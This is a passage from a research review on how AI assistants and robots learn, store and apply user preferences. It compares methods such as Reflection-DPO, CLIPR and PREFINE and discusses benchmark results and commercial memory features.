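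The training method, Reflection-DPO, compares a student model with a teacher that has the user's preferences in its prompt. The student works through a task, and at each step the teacher proposes what it would have done. Suppose the student is about to serve the cereal, but the teacher would add almonds. The student can't learn much by copying the teacher, because nothing so far suggests that this user likes almonds. It therefore writes a question that might have helped, such as whether the user wants any toppings. The method measures how useful the question $q$ is by

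$$\Delta_q = P(a^t \mid q, x) - P(a^t \mid x),$$

where $a^t$ is the teacher's action, $x$ is everything that has happened so far, and the probabilities are the student's own. If the question makes the teacher's action sufficiently more likely, it becomes the training example. If not, the teacher's action does, provided the student already considers it plausible. Otherwise the method discards the step. Like the value of information, $\Delta_q$ rates a question by its effect on what the robot does next rather than by how much it reveals about the user.

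Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the student on pairs of outputs. It makes the better output more likely than it originally was for the student, without a separate reward model. The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B with simulated users who did not appear in training.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, may ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
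| Untrained, writes out its reasoning | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on its own best attempts | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO did better than the other trained model and the untrained models that chose when to ask. Much of its advantage may come from asking more questions. It asked four times as many as the untrained model, and the comparison included no model that asked around ten questions without the special training. Without the step that adds questions, the student satisfied only 16.5% of preferences, fewer than a model that never asks. It had learned to copy choices that made sense only to someone who knew the user.

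Much of the difficulty has nothing to do with elicitation. Even with every preference in its prompt, the teacher violated about a third of those that applied. Sometimes it fetched the butter and toasted the bread but did not butter the toast.

Ten questions would be a lot for a user to answer, and this robot would ask them again the next day because it keeps no memory of the user. Its training also doesn't penalise asking questions, whereas the method of Sun and colleagues does. Patel and colleagues suggest adding a penalty and using what the robot learned on earlier occasions.

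### Asking less of the user

Some people find even a simple choice between two robot movements tiring. Shankar and colleagues showed ten adults with partial or complete paralysis videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and approaching the user. They wanted to learn how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it is doing, and how far away it should stay. Each participant tried three ways of expressing these preferences.

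Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 choices. Participants made about 41 in half an hour before the researchers stopped them to prevent extreme fatigue. A questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average, and free comments, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes and 16 seconds. Participants rated the comments as less demanding than the comparisons on every measure. They also rated the comments as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher. The researchers attributed the higher effort and frustration to one participant who was still exhausted from the comparisons.

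A language model turns the comments into robot settings. For each phase of the task, it sorts what the user said using a framework from occupational therapy, separating, for example, a physical need for more space from a fear of being hit. It then writes a default setting with any exceptions and the reason for each, such as staying further away on one side because the user feels unsafe there. Finally, it converts these statements into a decision tree for each setting, made of yes-or-no questions about things the robot can observe. The system produces ten sets of trees, and a different language model picks the set with the fewest structural errors.

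Two experts checked all 42 of the model's statements about preferences and found that the trees represented each one correctly. Participants mostly agreed that the resulting settings suited them, and three occupational therapists generally judged them safe. But no robot carried out the settings, so participants approved them without experiencing them. The comparison also understates how efficient pairwise choices can be, because a method that selected informative pairs would need far fewer than 153. The study is stronger evidence for letting people comment freely than for the accuracy of the trees, since it did not test whether the questionnaire would have produced better settings in less time.

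PARAssist learns which tasks a user wants help with, without asking for feedback, by comparing the tasks they do themselves with those they ask the robot to do. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, including strength, reaching overhead, bending down and memory. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then estimates the probability $PS_i$ that the user would want help with a task that makes those demands.

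When the user makes a vague request, such as "help me with the laundry", the system generates ten possible tasks. It scores each for relevance to the situation and the user's recent activity, $RS_i$, and ranks them by

$$OS_i = RS_i \times PS_i.$$

Aliasghari and Nejat recorded three versions of a user who asked for help only with reaching high, only with bending, or only with heavy lifting. The laundry request was the same each time, but the most frequent suggestion was to fetch a garment from the top of the dryer in the reaching version, pick up a sock from the floor in the bending version, and bring the detergent in the lifting version. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the top two suggestions fitted the user's pattern and helped to start the wash. Without the preference score, neither of the top two fitted the pattern in 7 of 10 reaching trials and 6 of 10 lifting trials.

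Because PARAssist describes tasks by what they require of a person, it can apply what it learned from one chore to another that involves different objects. But the recorded users followed their patterns exactly. A real person might carry a heavy box because the robot is too slow, or cook because they enjoy it, and the system would infer that they don't want help with lifting or cooking. With its more accurate settings, it also took about a minute to produce suggestions, which is long enough for many people to finish a small chore, such as picking up a sock, themselves. Aliasghari and Nejat have not yet tested it in a user study.

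### New layouts and new tasks

A robot that knows what its user wants must still be able to do it in rooms where it has never practised. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and directly control a simulated robot arm. The instruction states both the task and the preference, so the robot does not need to elicit or remember the preference.

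The benchmark has 312 tasks in four suites, which cover single preferences, the effect of more training data, conflicts, and combinations of two preferences. A fifth suite has reworded versions of some of the instructions, from which the robot has to infer the preference. For example, the instruction mentions that a mug has just come out of the microwave instead of telling the robot to pick it up by the handle. The main measure is preference satisfaction. Each attempt gets 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for following the preference, but always 0 if the robot fails the task.

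The table shows the average marks, as percentages, for $\pi_{0.5}$, the strongest of six models before any training on preferences. Training meant fine-tuning it on demonstrations that followed the stated preferences. The last column covers the same tasks and preferences as in training, but with a new scene layout.

| Type of preference | Before training | After training, familiar layouts | After training, new layouts |
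|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, such as avoiding part of the table | 24.4 | 85.4 | 43.4 |
| Technique, such as turning a mug's handle outward | 25.0 | 76.7 | 26.9 |
| Choice of object or place, based on a user profile | 19.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |

Before training, the robot completed at least 97% of the tasks with preferences about movement or technique, but mostly ignored the preferences. After training, it followed them in familiar layouts. Across all three types, preference satisfaction reached 82.5% in those layouts but fell to 28.4% in new ones.

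Most of that fall came from the robot failing the task itself, as its success rate dropped from 85.0% to 37.5%. Its average score on the tasks it did complete (satisfaction divided by success rate) fell much less, from 97% to 76%. In new layouts, preferences about technique held up best, at 94%. Those based on a user profile held up worst, at 61%, so the robot often finished the task with the wrong object or in the wrong place.

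More demonstrations helped in new layouts, but performance remained poor when the task changed as well. The robot also had trouble separating preferences it had learned together. After training on preference A alone and on A combined with B, it never followed B by itself, although it completed 37.5% of the tasks that tested B alone.

Mixing in ordinary demonstrations without preferences made the robot better at inferring preferences from context. Preference satisfaction in the fifth suite rose from 42.6% to 70.1%, but for movement preferences in familiar layouts it fell from 85.4% to 66.1%.

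The tests used simulated arms and preferences that are easy to state in words, so they provide little evidence about force or comfort. They do show that a robot can be given a correct written preference and still fail to act on it in a new setting. A household robot's mistake in an unfamiliar kitchen may therefore come from how it controls its arm rather than from what it has recorded about the user.

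## What makes a stored preference unstructured

Most assistants record user preferences as ordinary sentences. Google's *Configure personalization and memory*, a guide to the workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise, gives "Personal Preference: You like coffee" as an example of a saved memory. This is enough for a robot or assistant to suggest coffee, but not to decide whether to bring it at nine in the evening, or whether to choose it over tea for a user who likes both. The sentence also doesn't show whether the user stated the preference or the assistant inferred it from a couple of coffee orders.

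### What has no fixed place in free text

A stored preference is unstructured if it is free text in which these four things have no fixed place that a program can read:

- its scope, meaning the situations in which it holds, such as after two o'clock for Ruth's limit on caffeine
- its strength, or how much the user minds if the assistant ignores it
- its priority when it conflicts with another preference
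- the evidence for it, meaning what the user said or did, and when

Free text can include all four. A note could record that Ruth told the assistant on 3 March that she never has caffeine after two and would rather go without a hot drink than break this rule. But the next note may give the time as "in the evening" or leave it out, so a program can't reliably find it without a language model to interpret the sentence. A structured record would keep the time in its own field, and an empty field would mean that the assistant hasn't learned a time. When a sentence mentions no time, Ruth may want the rule to apply all day, or the assistant may never have asked.

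A record can have fields for some of these things and not others. PrefDisco's profiles record the strength of every attribute as a weight, but have no field for evidence. AdaHome's entries include the date and purpose of each request, but not how much the user cared.

### Explicit or implicit, text or numbers

Whether a stored preference is structured doesn't depend on how the assistant learned it. Xu and colleagues note that a system can store an explicitly stated preference as a reward vector, an embedding (a list of numbers that a neural network produces) or a natural-language prompt. Implicit evidence can also be stored as text or numbers. CIPHER turns an edit into a short description, while PARAssist turns the chores a person hands over into numerical weights.

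Nor does it depend on whether the record consists of words or numbers, since both can have defined parts or lack them.

| | Defined parts | No defined parts |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A form with the entries "drink: cold" and "when: meals" | A transcript or summary |
| Numbers | One weight for each named feature, as in OPEN | An embedding |

### Rules, labels and vectors

A numbered list of rules is unstructured unless the numbers rank the rules and a program enforces the ranking. Hyk and Saisubramanian describe the preferences that their own method learns as structured, and they argue that earlier methods generalise poorly because they often store preferences in unstructured form. But the numbers in such a list only give each rule a position. In one of their printed examples, the rules tell a kitchen robot to serve drinks cold, avoid caffeine after lunch, and prefer plain or lightly sweet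 drinks. At 3 pm the user asks for a drink, and the options are hot coffee, iced tea and cola. Coffee, cola and ordinary iced tea all contain caffeine, so every option breaks the caffeine rule, and the list doesn't show which rule can be broken. The model chose the iced tea, which it described as "non-caffeinated style". The user would probably have agreed, but the model had to decide for itself which rule mattered less.

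Labels help a little more. Gemini Enterprise's list has an entry labelled "Writing Style", which a program could fetch whenever the assistant writes something. Another label, "Project Walby", works as a scope because it names the project that an instruction about proposals applies to. But a program can't treat every label as a scope, because "Personal Preference" only describes the kind of entry that follows. The list is structured by topic, but the text after each label is unstructured.

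A program can compute with a learned user vector, for example to measure how similar two users are, but no single number in it stands for caffeine or two o'clock. The vector is neither structured nor unstructured in the sense used here, because its parts have no stated meaning and it isn't free text. Ruth can't check it or correct one preference in it, and a different language model usually can't use it without further training.

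### From transcript to rule

Text records also differ in how much interpretation the system does before storing them. Suppose Ruth says at lunch, "Something cold, please, I always want that with food."

| Form | What the assistant might store | Example of a system |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Ruth's exact words and the rest of the conversation | GATE |
| Summary | "Ruth is trying to eat better and likes cold drinks with food. She often has guests for lunch." | ChatGPT's current memory |
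| Memory note | "Likes cold drinks with food." | PAHF |
| Rule | "With meals, always serve a cold drink." | TidyBot |

A transcript preserves the evidence, but the model has to interpret it again for every task, and the text gets longer with every conversation. A summary combines many statements and drops most of the wording. A memory note holds one preference, so the user can check or delete it without affecting the others. A rule specifies what the assistant should do, so the model that writes it has to decide in advance which situations the preference covers.

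Turning a conversation into a rule can remove the limits on a preference. In a conversation that Hyk and Saisubramanian quote, the assistant asks whether the user likes drinks with a meal hot or cold. The user says cold, even with hot food. The resulting rule is "Always serve drinks cold; never hot." Unless one of the 11 turns that the paper leaves out dealt with other occasions, the rule has lost its limit to meals. The robot applied it to a 3 pm request that didn't mention a meal. A transcript would have kept the question, which shows that the user was talking about drinks with meals.

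### What commercial assistants keep

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's 2026 help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Its older memory was a list of separate notes, which ChatGPT usually wrote only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a new system, explains that these notes missed whatever ChatGPT hadn't written down and went out of date. A background process now reads many conversations and continually updates a broader summary. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense after the trip.

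Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Claude's older memory was a summary of the user's chats, refreshed every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude now saves individual topics during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these topics as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. Both companies present their change as a way to keep memory up to date.

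According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot remembers details such as communication style, work goals and recurring tasks, merges related memories and updates outdated ones. Gemini can use past chats and instructions, and users can also connect their email, photos, YouTube history and search data. Much of what Gemini can consult is therefore raw evidence that no one has turned into a statement of preference.

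ChatGPT and Claude both offer a limited way to set a preference's scope. Claude has a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT offers a similar setting. Ruth could plan lunches for guests in a separate project so that the guests' tastes don't affect her grocery order. But a project can't restrict a preference to a time of day, such as after two o'clock.

ChatGPT can also show the sources that contributed to a reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, and Claude links to past chats when it refers to them. However, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete what either assistant saved from it, so a memory can remain after the evidence for it is gone.

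Neither company's documentation describes a field for how strong a preference is or which of two conflicting preferences takes priority. OpenAI lists "automatic prioritization" among the possible controls for saved memories but doesn't explain what it ranks. The products may store more internally than they show to users.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that its assistant has become better at using what it stores. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that ChatGPT's score for following preferences in these tests rose from 55.3% with the 2025 system to 71.3% with the 2026 system. But the 2025 system already combined saved notes with an earlier version of the background process, so the gain doesn't show that summaries work better than notes.

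### How CLIPR writes and revises rules

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared rules with transcripts more directly. Their method, CLIPR (Conversational Learning for Inferring Preferences and Reasoning), starts with ten or so examples of the tasks that the assistant will face. Each example lists several acceptable actions, but not the one the user would choose. CLIPR then works as follows:

1. The language model compares the examples with the conversation so far and lists the attributes that are still unresolved. An attribute is unresolved if the options in at least one example differ on it and the user hasn't yet said how to treat it.
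2. The model asks the user about one of these attributes and adds the answer to the conversation.
3. It repeats these steps until it judges that it knows enough or reaches its limit, which was ten questions in the dataset tests.
4. It uses the conversation and the examples to write a numbered list of rules. When it later chooses an action, its prompt contains these rules in place of the conversation.

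The examples keep the questions relevant. If none of them offers a choice between hot and cold drinks, nothing in them prompts the model to generate a question about temperature. Unlike CAPE, CLIPR doesn't calculate which question would reveal the most.

A second version, Adaptive CLIPR, revises the rules as it works. It needs to know whether each of its choices was the one the user wanted, so in real use the user would have to accept or reject every decision. The system processes tasks in batches and records its accuracy on each one. A part of the system called the critic steps in when accuracy on the latest batch, $acc$, is unusually low:

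$$\mu - acc > \alpha\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the accuracies so far, and $\alpha$ was 1.5 in the main experiments. Suppose that the first four batches scored 80%, 90%, 80% and 90%. If the fifth scores 60%, the mean is 80% and the standard deviation about 11 points. The drop of 20 points exceeds the threshold of about 16, so the critic steps in. If the fifth scores 80%, it does not.

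The critic then judges whether the failures point to a gap in the rules. If they do, it can ask the user a question and propose a revision. For example, it might replace a general rule about healthy options with a rule that drinks should be both healthy and cold. The system adopts the new rules only if they are at least as accurate as the old ones on the tasks it has handled since the last revision.

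To test this safeguard, a person deliberately gave the system misleading feedback. The safeguard rejected 58 of the 60 proposed revisions, and final accuracy was 1.6 to 4.7 points higher with it than without it, depending on the dataset.

The same check could block a genuine change of preference. If Ruth switches from tea to coffee, the old rule still fits most of her recent choices, so a correct new rule would look worse until she had asked for coffee enough times. If the rules are wrong from the start, accuracy is low throughout and may never drop sharply enough to trigger the critic. When Adaptive CLIPR started with rules that contradicted every preference, it still improved significantly on all three datasets, but less than when it started with no rules.

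### Rules compared with transcripts

The dataset tests used three synthetic users, whose answers came from a language model with a fixed preference profile. The annotators of AmbiK, the kitchen dataset, disagreed, so Hyk and Saisubramanian wrote 57 preference rules for one invented person. They ranked them so that, for example, a general preference for ceramic wouldn't override a preference for a frying pan. In Housekeep, the robot chooses among eight places to store an object. The synthetic user prefers the type of place that annotators accepted most often, so this user resembles an average of the annotators.

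In the third dataset, Mobile Manipulation, the robot chooses which object to fetch. When the user asks for a soda, they prefer Coke, then Pepsi, then Sprite. When they ask for a sweet drink, they prefer Coke, then Sprite, then Pepsi. A note that the user prefers Pepsi to Sprite would be right for one request and wrong for the other. The researchers' answer keys for this dataset and AmbiK are structured, with conditions and priorities that a program can apply, but the methods under test store preferences as text.

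The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the user's preferences, averaged over five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Method | What it stores | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive CLIPR | Rules, revised during the test | 84.6 | 42.5 | 67.1 |
| CLIPR | Rules from a conversation | 82.6 | 41.6 | 66.3 |
| GATE | Transcript of a conversation | 62.3 | 31.4 | 58.8 |
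| TidyBot | Rules from examples of the user's choices | 78.6 | 35.8 | 31.6 |
| Examples in the prompt | The examples themselves | 82.4 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| CIPHER (semantic version) | Descriptions learned from feedback | 71.7 | 42.1 | 58.4 |

CLIPR beat GATE on all three datasets, by about 20, 10 and 8 points, although GATE's conversations had 15 turns. Revising the rules added two points at most, so the lead doesn't depend on the extra feedback Adaptive CLIPR receives.

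But both methods store free text, so comparing their scores tests the value of compiling a conversation into rules, not the value of formal structure. Even that test is imperfect, because CLIPR sees examples of the tasks when it writes its questions and rules, whereas GATE's original design gives the model only a short description of the domain. Part of CLIPR's lead may come from better questions. A cleaner test would give the same model one CLIPR conversation, first as a transcript and then as rules.

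TidyBot and raw examples in the prompt can be compared more closely because both use examples of the user's choices. The raw examples did better than TidyBot's rules on AmbiK and Housekeep and worse on Mobile Manipulation, but the differences of two to four points were small compared with the variation between models. Wu and colleagues had found that rules worked clearly better when they tested TidyBot with a version of GPT-3, so summarising the examples may help newer models less. On Mobile Manipulation, neither method beat the 33.8% that models scored with no information about the user, perhaps because a few choices reveal little about a full ranking.

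CIPHER performed almost as well as CLIPR on Housekeep, but it needs feedback throughout and calls the language model much more often. Its accuracy per call was 6% to 15% of Adaptive CLIPR's.

Rules can also remain useful after the model that wrote them is replaced. In their introduction, Hyk and Saisubramanian claim "minimal accuracy loss" when one model uses another's rules, although the results of their swaps were mixed. They take the successful swaps as evidence that the rules capture what the user wants rather than the quirks of one model. But another model can also read a transcript, so this portability may be an advantage of text in general rather than of rules.

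### The study with 30 people

Hyk and Saisubramanian also asked 30 people aged 18 to 30 to try Adaptive CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER in random order. For Adaptive CLIPR and GATE, the system first asked up to five open questions about the participant's kitchen preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then chose actions in the 55 kitchen scenarios, of which 14 resembled the examples used for learning and 41 did not.

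| Scenarios | Adaptive CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (14) | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Unfamiliar (41) | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

In familiar scenarios, the rules beat GATE's transcript by 14.5 points, a statistically significant lead of about two scenarios per person. In unfamiliar scenarios, which are the better test of transfer, the lead was only 2 points, or less than one scenario per person. For the unfamiliar scenarios, the researchers report a significant advantage over CIPHER but not over GATE.

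All three methods also scored higher on the unfamiliar scenarios, even though the researchers had designed them to be harder. In a separate test on the same scenarios, models with no information about the user chose correctly in 78.7% of the unfamiliar scenarios and 55.4% of the familiar ones. Common sense was therefore enough for most of the unfamiliar scenarios, which left little room for one way of storing preferences to beat another.

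Participants found Adaptive CLIPR less demanding and less frustrating than the other methods. The paper reports that 93.8% of participants agreed that the rules represented their true preferences. No whole number of people out of 30 gives that percentage, so it must be out of a different total.

With a simulated user and 15 turns of conversation, GATE's transcript scored 100% in familiar scenarios and CLIPR's rules scored 94.6%. In unfamiliar scenarios, the transcript scored 96.3% and the rules 97.6%. The transcript of a long conversation with a consistent user therefore seems to work about as well as rules. The gap may be larger with real people because their conversations were shorter, their answers were less consistent, or Adaptive CLIPR received feedback on its choices during the test but GATE did not.

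## Why a preference stored as text may fail to reach a new task

Hyk and Saisubramanian blame unstructured storage for the poor generalisation of earlier methods. But CLIPR also stores text, and in unfamiliar scenarios its rules scored only two points higher than a transcript. The claim may still be right, because the argument for it doesn't depend on their results. The argument has five steps, and other researchers' benchmarks provide evidence on each.

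### The argument, applied to a grocery order

1. To use a preference in a new task, a system has to know the reason for it, its scope, its strength and its priority over other preferences.
2. Stored text usually leaves some of these out.
3. The model therefore has to infer the missing parts every time it uses the preference.
4. Models do this unreliably.
5. Preferences stored as text therefore transfer worse than preferences stored with these parts.

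Suppose Ruth's assistant kept only the note "Prefers fruit to crisps" and must now order her weekly groceries. The note is enough for choosing her snacks, but what it implies for breakfast cereal depends on why she prefers fruit. If she wants to eat better, the assistant should pick a cereal with little sugar. If she just finds crisps greasy, the note has no bearing on cereal. The note also leaves out the preference's scope, strength and priority. The assistant needs the scope to decide whether to stop buying crisps for her guests, the strength to decide whether to buy strawberries in January, when they cost three times as much, and the priority if she has also asked for a smaller bill.

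A language model can infer all of this, perhaps correctly. But it has to do so again next week, and may then buy sugary cereal after choosing plain oats the week before. If the record included the entry "reason: wants to eat better", the model would not have to infer the reason each time.

### When a new task depends on the reason

People's tastes in different areas of life often share a reason. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test on this in *Towards Natural Personalization*. Each of their 100 invented users has ten original preferences, which come up in conversations with an assistant, and three generalised preferences, which never do. GPT-4.1 wrote the generalised preferences by looking for a reason behind several of the original ones. For example, one user likes street food because she finds fine dining unadventurous, stays in quirky hotels because they inspire her work, and enjoys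 unconventional make-up. GPT-4.1 inferred that she values novelty and would prefer independent films to formulaic blockbusters. What she said about food and hotels doesn't mention films, and is connected to her taste in films only by her liking for novelty.

The example also shows that such inferences are uncertain, since many adventurous eaters enjoy blockbusters. Guo and colleagues require a generalised preference to concern a neighbouring area of life, and it is debatable whether films are close enough to hotels and make-up to qualify. They checked by hand that each inference was reasonable, but they couldn't ask the users whether it was true because the users are invented.

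*MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead used real behaviour, in the form of Amazon reviews written over several years. In one test, a model read a customer's reviews of other kinds of product and predicted how many stars, from one to five, the customer would give a home or kitchen product. With no reviews, GPT-5 was off by 0.43 stars on average. Reviews of electronics cut the error to 0.30, while reviews of books barely helped. In a separate test, reviews of other home and kitchen products gave an error of 0.26.

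Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge electronics and kitchen goods by similar standards, such as brand, durability and function. Reviews could also help just by showing that a customer gives almost everything five stars, but book reviews would often show that too. The results therefore support a weaker version of the first step, that preferences carry over where the same reasons apply. GPT-5 got most of the benefit from raw reviews, so the results don't show that anyone has to write the reasons down.

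GPT-5's error was higher with the customer's reviews of electronics, books and personal care products together (0.35) than with the electronics reviews alone, apparently because the extra reviews distracted it. But when the task was to rank products by how much they would interest the customer, GPT-5 did best with all three kinds of review. Summarising the reviews or storing them as notes helped only with some tasks and models, and no method was best for all of them.

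### What stored text leaves out

A preference often loses its limits when it is written as text, as when CLIPR turned a wish for cold drinks with meals into a rule that drinks should always be cold. But the model that wrote the rule could have kept the words "with meals". One of the preferences in Guo and colleagues' data, also a plain sentence, records that a user chooses herbal tea and fruit over sodas and sweets because she values a balanced lifestyle. If Ruth's assistant had a note like that about her, it could use the reason to choose a cereal. A developer could instruct the assistant to include the reason and any limits in every note.

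Yoon and colleagues tested a related idea with their tool-calling benchmark, in which a model has to infer, for example, that someone who books cheap restaurants would want an economy seat. Their method, PREFINE, keeps a short free-text hypothesis about the user's preferences. After each session, a language model proposes a new version, and a verifier, also a language model, checks it against everything the user has done so far. The evidence must support the hypothesis, which must also be general enough to reuse, specific enough to act on, and consistent over time. If the hypothesis fails, the first model revises it using the verifier's feedback on why it failed, up to five times.

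The table gives average scores out of 100 for five models, including GPT-5, when the current session contained no clues. The columns show how often the value the model needed had appeared in the user's past calls.

| What the model receives | Repeatedly | Once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| Structured user profiles (LangMem) | 44.6 | 43.0 | 16.5 |
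| Linked notes (A-MEM) | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| A verified hypothesis (PREFINE) | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

The last column measures transfer, where only PREFINE did better than the full history. A-MEM's linked notes helped considerably when the value was recorded somewhere but did harm when it wasn't. A memory can therefore store a user's choices well without capturing what those choices have in common.

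Most of PREFINE's improvement came from verification. In a further test, PREFINE scored 57.9 on average across three models and all three kinds of task. Without the verifier it scored 21.5, and letting the model revise its hypothesis five times without verification lowered the score to 13.4. Using the full history gave a score of 29.7. A short text can therefore be much better or much worse than the record it replaces, depending on how carefully the system writes it.

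LangMem's profiles didn't go through the same verification as PREFINE's, so PREFINE's lead doesn't show that text is better than structure. The gap also nearly closed when Yoon and colleagues added seven functions that hadn't existed when the systems built their memories. PREFINE scored 66.7 to LangMem's 66.0 with one model, and 43.7 to 41.0 with another.

The preferences in this benchmark are also unusually easy to state in a sentence. There are only five: low cost, high cost, saving energy, doing things alone, and a favourite celebrity. None has a condition such as Ruth's two o'clock limit, and each request depends on only one preference, so the model never has to decide which takes priority. Even so, PREFINE's score when the value had never appeared was less than half its score when the value had appeared repeatedly. Some of those failures came from poor hypotheses. In a manual check,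 the final hypothesis captured at least one of the user's preferences in 83% of histories. The models' tool calls were about 11 points more accurate when the hypothesis agreed with the user's preferences than when it contradicted them.

### Finding a note, understanding it and acting on it

Before a model can work out what a note implies for a new task, the system has to find the note. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) separate these two problems. They gave 16 systems the conversations of 50 invented people, who had 1,000 preferences between them, and tested each preference twice, in separate sessions. One test asks about the preference directly, for example whether the user has seasonal allergies. The other asks for something the preference should affect, such as a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. An answer passes the second test only if it takes the preference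 into account better than the same model's answer without memory.

Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which read all the conversations in its prompt, did best, but it acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it had to read the conversations itself and 54.6% with Mem0, which extracts short factual statements from conversations in advance. For transcripts, this supports the third step of the argument, because a weak model did much better when it didn't have to reinterpret the conversations for every request. But Mem0's statements are also text, so this compares raw text with processed text.

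Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases in which the system with Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it. They first added the passage where the preference came up to the model's prompt. This fixed 30.7% of the cases, in which the system had failed to find the right information. For the remaining cases, they added a plain statement of the preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". This fixed another 53.0% of the 722, in which the model had the right passage but hadn't inferred what it implied about the user. In the last 16.2%, the model didn't act on the preference even when it was stated plainly.

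The main problem depended on how the preference had come up. When the user had stated it outright, supplying the passage that contained it fixed 48.7% of the failures. When the user had only mentioned it in passing, for instance in an email they wanted the assistant to polish, 69.6% of the failures were problems of understanding. Systems like Mem0 may miss even a clearly stated preference because they usually search for notes that resemble the request, and a new task shares fewer words and topics with the conversation in which the user expressed the preference. For example, a search based on a request for a picnic spot may miss a note about pollen.

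Interpretation was thus the most common point of failure, as expected from the argument. But the remedy was an ordinary sentence that specified no scope, strength or priority, and the model inferred from it that pollen matters at a picnic.

This remedy would probably work less well in practice. The researchers supplied the sentence knowing which preference mattered, so including it in the prompt was a strong hint. An assistant with hundreds of notes has to choose among them. Feng and colleagues also retested only the failures, and almost any change to the prompt might have turned some borderline failures into successes.

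Preferences about health and emotional difficulties were the least likely to affect the answers, although the systems recalled the emotional ones better than any other kind. Applying health and emotional preferences often takes more reasoning. If a user likes Thai food, the assistant can suggest a Thai restaurant, but it is less obvious how stress at work should change advice about productivity.

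### What a reminder can fix

A model may also fail to use a preference because it doesn't consider the user's preferences at all. This was the main finding of *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PrefEval, an early benchmark of 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. The researchers chose questions whose ordinary answers would probably violate the preference. For example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Between the preference and the question, the researchers inserted unrelated exchanges from real conversations with chatbots.

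In tests, six models from 2023 and 2024 gave a helpful answer that respected an explicit preference 62% to 80% of the time when the question came almost immediately after it. After ten unrelated exchanges, this fell to between 10% and 17%. The paper's abstract gives a figure below 10% for most models, which is closer to the results for implied preferences than to those for explicit ones.

Zhao and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model to consider the user's preferences. With this reminder, accuracy after ten exchanges rose to at least 85% for five of the six models. The table shows the results for more capable models on questions about restaurants.

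| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

The reminder doesn't change how the preference is stored or add any information about it. If it can raise GPT-4o's score from 7% to 98%, most of the failures after ten exchanges came from a lack of attention to the preference rather than from its form. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on most of the benchmark's topics and tested it on the rest. Without a reminder, the fine-tuned model followed preferences better than the original did with one, although the preferences were still plain sentences in a conversation.

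After 300 exchanges, or about 100,000 tokens, the reminder helped some models much less. A short note in the prompt, either as free text or as a structured record, would avoid the need to search such a long conversation.

With a reminder, the model also doesn't have to work out for itself that some preference matters for the question. In ordinary use, the assistant doesn't know in advance which requests need a reminder, and if every request includes one, the model may apply preferences where they don't belong. In PrefEval, reminders and similar prompts also led models to invent preferences or to refuse to answer because they couldn't find one.

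PrefEval mostly tests whether a model follows a preference the user has expressed. Guo and colleagues used a similar reminder with generalised preferences, which the model has to infer. The users had revealed their original preferences gradually by talking about their experiences over several sessions, which totalled about 37,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 graded each answer on whether it recognised the preference, followed it and was useful.

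All seven models did worse on generalised preferences than on original ones. With the reminder, five of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, scored higher on generalised preferences than they had on original ones without it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but stayed below their scores on the original preferences. The other five had probably been ignoring both kinds of preference, so they had more room to improve. The GPT-5 models were already much better at using original preferences, and their remaining difficulty seems to lie in inferring the generalised preferences from the original ones. It may also have been reasonable for them not to apply the generalised preferences, which are GPT-4.1's guesses.

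Better models have reduced the problem. On restaurant questions after ten exchanges, o3 followed the user's preference ten times as often as GPT-4o did without a reminder. The claim that models are unreliable therefore needs continual retesting, and results from GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini are weak evidence of how a current assistant would behave. But models are still worse at acting on a clearly stated preference than at recalling it. In Feng and colleagues' study, Claude 4.6 Sonnet could recall 99.3% of the preferences that users had stated outright but often failed to act on them.

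### Carrying a way of working into a new task

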